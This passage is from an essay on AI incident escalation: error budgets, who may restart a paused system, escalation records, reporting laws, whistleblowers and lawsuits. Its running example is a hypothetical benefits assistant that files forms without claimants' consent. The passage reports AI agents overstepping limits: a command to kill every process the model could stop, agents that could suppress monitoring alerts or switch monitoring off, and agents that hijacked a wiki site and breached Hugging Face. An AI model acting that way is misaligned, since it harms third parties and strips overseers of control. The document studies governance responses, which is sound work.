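One failure that OpenAI rated low shows how hard it is to grade severity. The model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command timed out and did no damage, so a rating based on the outcome would be low, but the same command might succeed next time. Aviation authorities investigate near misses for this reason, and a severity scale for AI should also account for what could easily have happened.

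The replay was fairly weak evidence for restoring access more widely. It covered failures OpenAI already knew about, and a monitor built in response to those failures should do well on them. The model also would not always repeat the same actions when given the same task. OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks or the share of bad actions the monitor caught, or say who ordered and ended the pause. But it restored access only to a limited group under monitoring, which requires much weaker evidence than a public release would.

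The pause could not undo everything. OpenAI quickly took down the public post, but others had already seen the method and went on to use it in their own work. Similarly, when OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o, it could not take back advice people had already received.

### Error budgets

Software companies often use an error budget, an idea that Google's engineers popularised, to decide when to slow down releases. If a team promises that its service will work 99.9% of the time, the service can fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The team can release new features until those minutes are used up, and then it stops and works on reliability.

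The benefits company could set a four-week budget for unauthorised forms. A limit of 0.1% allows 80 in 80,000 sessions, and an assistant at the approved rate would use about 40 of those. If a faulty update raises the count to 60 in one week and the other three weeks are normal, the total is 90. The team then has to stop adding tools and editing instructions, except to fix the problem, until the four-week total is back under 80.

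The budget gives the product owner, who wants frequent changes, a reason to care about unauthorised forms. It also settles when to stop making changes before anyone has a particular feature they want to release. But it can make harm seem acceptable. A team with 35 forms left near the end of the period may feel free to try something risky, even though each of those forms is a declaration that a claimant never approved. If the assistant's rate of unauthorised forms drifted to 0.09%, it would produce about 72 every four weeks and usually stay within budget, so the company would still need the cumulative-sum chart to detect the drift.

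A budget that allows a team a set number of failures each quarter makes no sense for a failure that could kill many people, because even one would be unacceptable.

### Who may restart a paused system

Pausing a system should be easy and restarting it somewhat harder, because a mistaken pause wastes some time and money, while a mistaken restart exposes people to a problem the company already knows about. But if the person who paused the system has to defend the decision to the chief executive before work can resume, they may hesitate next time.

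The benefits company could let the duty manager restart the assistant without further approval after a proven false alarm, as long as the manager gives a written reason. After a real fault, the people who approved the release would have to agree to the restart. They could require the assistant to pass the 20,000-session test again, with no more than 12 unauthorised forms, and to pass a separate set of sessions modelled on the recent failures.

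OpenAI lets the user of its long-running model decide whether the monitor was wrong and, if so, continue the work. This is quick, and the user knows what they asked for, but it leaves the decision to someone who wants the task finished. That seems acceptable for a minor alarm, but a second person should probably review anything that affects systems or people outside the task.

A company can also restart in stages. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a narrower, more secure way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It gave safety and alignment research priority access to the new, more secure systems.

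The benefits assistant could return in the same way, filing forms for 5% of claimants at first. At 1,000 sessions a week, the company would expect about one unauthorised form a week if the rate were still doubled, and one every two weeks if it had fallen back to 0.05%. The company would need about four months to tell these rates apart reliably, so a staged return would limit the harm from a failed repair but could not quickly show that the repair had worked.

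## What the written record of an escalation contains

A regulator, a court or a new manager may ask months after an alarm why the company kept its assistant running. By then the engineer who was on duty may have left, and staff will have changed the system many times. Knowing how things turned out will also make it hard to judge the original decision fairly. A record written at the time lets an outsider work out what people knew and why they acted as they did.

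### What an outsider needs

The company should record the versions of the model, instructions, tools and serving software, because the model's name alone doesn't identify the system that misbehaved. Faults in Anthropic's serving software made Claude's answers worse in 2025, and Grok's hateful posts followed a change to its instructions. The company should also record the version of the grader that counts failures, because a change in the grader can look like a change in the model.

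The outsider also needs to know the limit, who set it and when, since a limit set after the result proves little. The record should give the observed rate, the number of sessions it is based on, and the range of true rates that could plausibly explain it.

The company should record when the problem began, when someone noticed it, when each person in the escalation chain heard about it, and when someone acted. Readers can then tell whether the response was slow because monitoring missed the problem for weeks or because managers took weeks to act after someone noticed it.

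The rest is the name of the person who decided, any objections, the action taken, and what would close the case or reopen it.

### Gate records and release memorandums

Software can write part of the record automatically. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, proposes release gates that produce a machine-readable entry for every check. Each entry contains the measure, its value, the threshold, the decision (pass, block or throttle), a link to the evidence, the time, and the digital key of whoever signed it. Each gate also receives the identity of the model, the version of the code, and the person or program that submitted them. It stores a hash of each evidence file (a short code computed from the file's contents) so that anyone can check whether the file has changed since.

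The value in each entry is a single number or a yes or no. Catapang wants confidence intervals for some fairness tests, but the entry has no field for them, for dissent, or for what would reopen the decision. The design is also untested, as Catapang published a plan for evaluating it but left the experiments for later.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) proposes a release memorandum for decisions about publishing a model's weights. In it, the company names the period it is considering and the groups a release would affect. It estimates each group's chance of getting a comparable model with and without the release, gives its evidence, and states what would reopen the decision.

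Such a memorandum might contain estimates like Commey's illustrative figures, in which skilled attackers obtain a substitute for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders, such as volunteers who maintain software, at 0.70. The chance of having one within a year is 1 − e^(−0.95), or 61%, for attackers and 1 − e^(−0.70), or 50%, for defenders. Withholding the model would therefore leave a larger share of defenders than attackers without one. These estimates don't settle whether to withhold it, because publishing the weights would also help unskilled attackers who had little chance of finding a substitute. But if the company writes its estimates down, others can check them a year later. Commey would reopen the decision if a foreign developer published similar weights, the model became much cheaper to run, someone removed its safeguards, or the company failed to deliver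 promised protections.

A company can produce thousands of gate records a day, and they are hard to tamper with, but they don't show why anyone accepted a risk. A memorandum explains the reasoning, but it takes much longer to write and its writers can slant it. An escalation needs a record between the two, short enough for a duty manager to write the same day.

### One week's record for the benefits assistant

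Suppose that in the week of June 8 the benefits assistant files 24 unauthorised forms in 20,000 sessions, against an alarm level of 20. The company's record might look like this, with job titles in place of names:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Assistant 3.2, filing tool 2.0, serving software 5.1, grader 7. Instructions 41, live since June 10, tell the assistant not to repeat questions |
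| Alarm | 20 forms a week, set by the engineering team in March |
| Limit | 0.1% of sessions, set by the safety and legal teams before release |
| Observed | 24 forms in 20,000 sessions, or 0.12%. 95% interval 0.081% to 0.179%, not counting forms the grader missed |
| Detected | Monday, June 15, 9:00, by the weekly count |
| Notice given | Duty manager 9:40; product owner, safety team and legal team 10:15 |
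| Finding | The original test now gives 22 unauthorised forms in 20,000 sessions, up from 10 at approval. Medium severity |
| Decision | The duty manager restored instructions 40 at 13:30 |
| Dissent | The legal reviewer wanted filing switched off until the next weekly count. The duty manager refused because instructions 40 had passed the gate and some claimants would miss deadlines |
| Claimants | The company told all 24 by June 16 and withdrew 23 forms. One claimant checked the form and approved it |
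| Closes when | Two weeks in a row have fewer than 16 forms |
| Reopens if | The agency questions any of the 24 claimants, or anyone proposes the new instruction again |

The alarm and the limit need separate rows because they are easy to confuse. In 20,000 sessions, the 0.1% limit also works out at 20 forms. The week's count of 24 doesn't establish whether the assistant broke that limit, because the interval includes rates on both sides of 0.1%, but a gate record with a value of 24 and a threshold of 20 would suggest that it had. The count does show that the assistant's behaviour has almost certainly changed, because at the approved rate, a week with 24 or more unauthorised forms would come about once in 8,000 weeks.

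The dates also show that the new instruction was live for five days before anyone noticed its effect. The daily alarm didn't go off because no single day reached 7 forms.

The closing condition is a compromise between speed and certainty. The assistant has about a 90% chance of meeting it at the first attempt if the repair has worked, and about a 2% chance if the rate is still double what the company approved.

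### Writing down disagreement

The record should keep the legal reviewer's objection in the reviewer's own words, with the manager's answer beside it, even though the reviewer lost the argument. If the next count is high, the people who approved the release will know that the reviewer suggested a safer course and why the manager rejected it.

An objection also has to reach the people who make the final decision. The night before the shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that built its boosters argued against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them. The presidential commission found that the senior NASA officials who approved the launch had not known about the engineers' opposition.

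Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's non-concurrence procedure, an employee who disagrees with a document can attach written reasons, which go up the approval chain with the document and management's response. OpenAI has a similar procedure for training runs, called dissent reports, but has not announced one for releases.

Recorded objections become more useful as they accumulate. A company with 50 of them could look up what happened after each one and use that to decide how much weight to give the next hunch like the one about GPT-4o. Some staff might start objecting to everything to protect themselves, so the form should ask what they would do instead. Having to propose and defend a two-week delay, for example, makes it harder to object casually to a launch.

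### When the reasons for a release stop holding

OpenAI has committed to keeping one part of an escalation record. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". The Safety Advisory Group and outside experts can contribute. OpenAI does not promise to publish these conditions.

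A well-chosen condition can give earlier warning than a count of failures. In the previous section's example, all of the benefits assistant's unauthorised forms came from the 5% of sessions with ambiguous messages. The company could record at release that its justification for releasing the assistant depends on that share staying near 5%. If the share rose to 6%, there would be about 1,200 ambiguous sessions a week instead of 1,000, far more than chance would explain. The expected number of unauthorised forms would rise only from 10 to 12 a week, which nobody would notice for months.

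OpenAI's model reports set out its risk assessments and safeguards. For models covered by the EU AI Act, OpenAI will reassess the risk and update the report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for release. Its examples are further training that changes what the model can do, new uses or connections that increase the risk, and a serious incident.

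Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code of practice, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception could apply often, because OpenAI released a major model about every two months in the second half of 2026. At that pace, a new model is less than a month away about half the time, though customers may keep using the old one.

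### What companies must report

Companies have to send some of this information to governments. In the EU, the AI Act requires this, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines that companies can follow to show they comply.

| Rules | Reportable event | Recipient | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
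| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A safety incident | The state | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred |

The EU code calls for the most detail, including the chain of events, the company's response and an analysis of the root cause. A company can first send what it knows and complete the account later. It has to keep its records for at least five years.

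California requires much less. A report must cover the nature and date of the incident and whether it involved the use of a frontier model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The California Legislature lets developers amend a report when they learn more but does not require them to. A developer could comply without explaining who decided to keep the model running or whether anyone objected.

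Many alarming events are never reported to the state. SB 53 covers catastrophes and certain kinds of deception, but it covers the loss of control of a model or the theft of its weights only if someone dies or is injured. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider the Hugging Face breach reportable. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

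The benefits company's 24 forms would fall well below California's threshold too. In the EU, its lawyers would have to check whether sending claimants' details to the agency without permission was a personal data breach, which a company normally has 72 hours to report.

### Who can read the record

Directors can usually ask for any internal record, but only if they know it exists, which is a good reason to send them every overruled objection automatically.

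Outside assessors have recently gained more access to AI companies. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can learn what it was not allowed to see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

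That is far more than the six days METR and Redwood Research got after the Hugging Face breach. But Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Apollo and Transluce are also there to study models and tests. Neither has announced that it will review how OpenAI decides on releases.

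Regulators see some records that the public can't. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and state law keeps those summaries confidential. By January 1, 2027, the state must begin publishing yearly summaries of critical safety incidents, but these will be anonymised, according to National Law Review. Readers may learn that a model deceived its developer but not which model it was, so they won't be able to compare the incident with the developer's system card.

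Affected users need only a small part of the record, but they need it quickly. Each of the 24 claimants should get a copy of the form, the date the assistant filed it, and written confirmation that the assistant did so without their permission. If the agency later accuses one of them of fraud, that confirmation could be their best defence.

### Employees who report concerns

If a company leaves something out of its records, an employee may be the only person who can report it. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors every quarter. The California Legislature removed contractors from these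 protections before passing the bill, although companies use contractors for some testing.

The law offers much less protection to someone who goes to an outside safety group. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with one. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal think tank LawAI, who knew of no law protecting such disclosures and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Bullock reserved judgement on whether OpenAI was right to fire them.

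The three fired researchers believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company blames their handling of sensitive information, as Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the three shared. Some of it reportedly concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to keep secret. The researchers also warned that colleagues will now be afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. That is plausible whichever side is right, because staff who saw three safety researchers lose their jobs may keep quiet even if they don't know exactly which rule the three broke.

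Since August 2026, EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act. It can protect an employee who goes to the press after telling the authorities, if nobody takes appropriate action in time.

A company could make leaks less tempting by giving outside assessors the right to read escalation records and speak privately to the people named in them. An employee with a concern could then raise it with someone outside the management chain without handing over documents.

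### Candour and lawsuits

A detailed record can also hurt the company that wrote it. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including one that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned behaviour, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found.

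A cautious lawyer might advise the company to write less. Staff could discuss problems by phone, or route investigations through lawyers in the hope that a court will treat the resulting documents as privileged, meaning that the other side can't see them. Courts don't always agree. In 2020 a US court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, although the bank had commissioned it through its lawyers.

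Staying silent is also legally risky. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. Nolan describes the criticism OpenAI faced after its agents hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew about the hijacking for months and disclosed it only after independent researchers had revealed it. A company without records also can't show that it acted reasonably. If one of the 24 claimants sued the benefits company, the record would prove both that the assistant had filed a form without permission and that the company restored the old instruction within five hours of the alarm.

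The law could lower the fine for an AI company that reports an incident promptly and in full. Similarly, American pilots who accidentally break a rule can usually avoid punishment if they report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA, though not if they committed a crime or had an accident. The lower fine should not stop injured people from suing, because they did not agree to give up compensation in exchange for the company's honesty.

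### Whether records change decisions

There is little public evidence that escalation records change release decisions. OpenAI used the failures of its long-running model to develop new tests and monitoring before restoring access, so written incidents can at least change safeguards. But no AI company appears to have published a case in which a condition it recorded at release later came true and led it to restrict or withdraw the model. Decision-makers may also never see a record, as happened with NASA's waivers before the Challenger launch.

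There is somewhat better evidence that written commitments help outsiders apply pressure. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI in September 2026 of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control, and of possibly breaking California law. The group could make that accusation only because OpenAI had put the promise in writing.

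Companies could easily provide better evidence. Once a year, each could publish how many of its recorded conditions had been met, how many escalations resulted, and how often it then changed, restricted or withdrew a model. It could do this without revealing dangerous details, and a company that reported hundreds of escalations but no changes would have to explain why.
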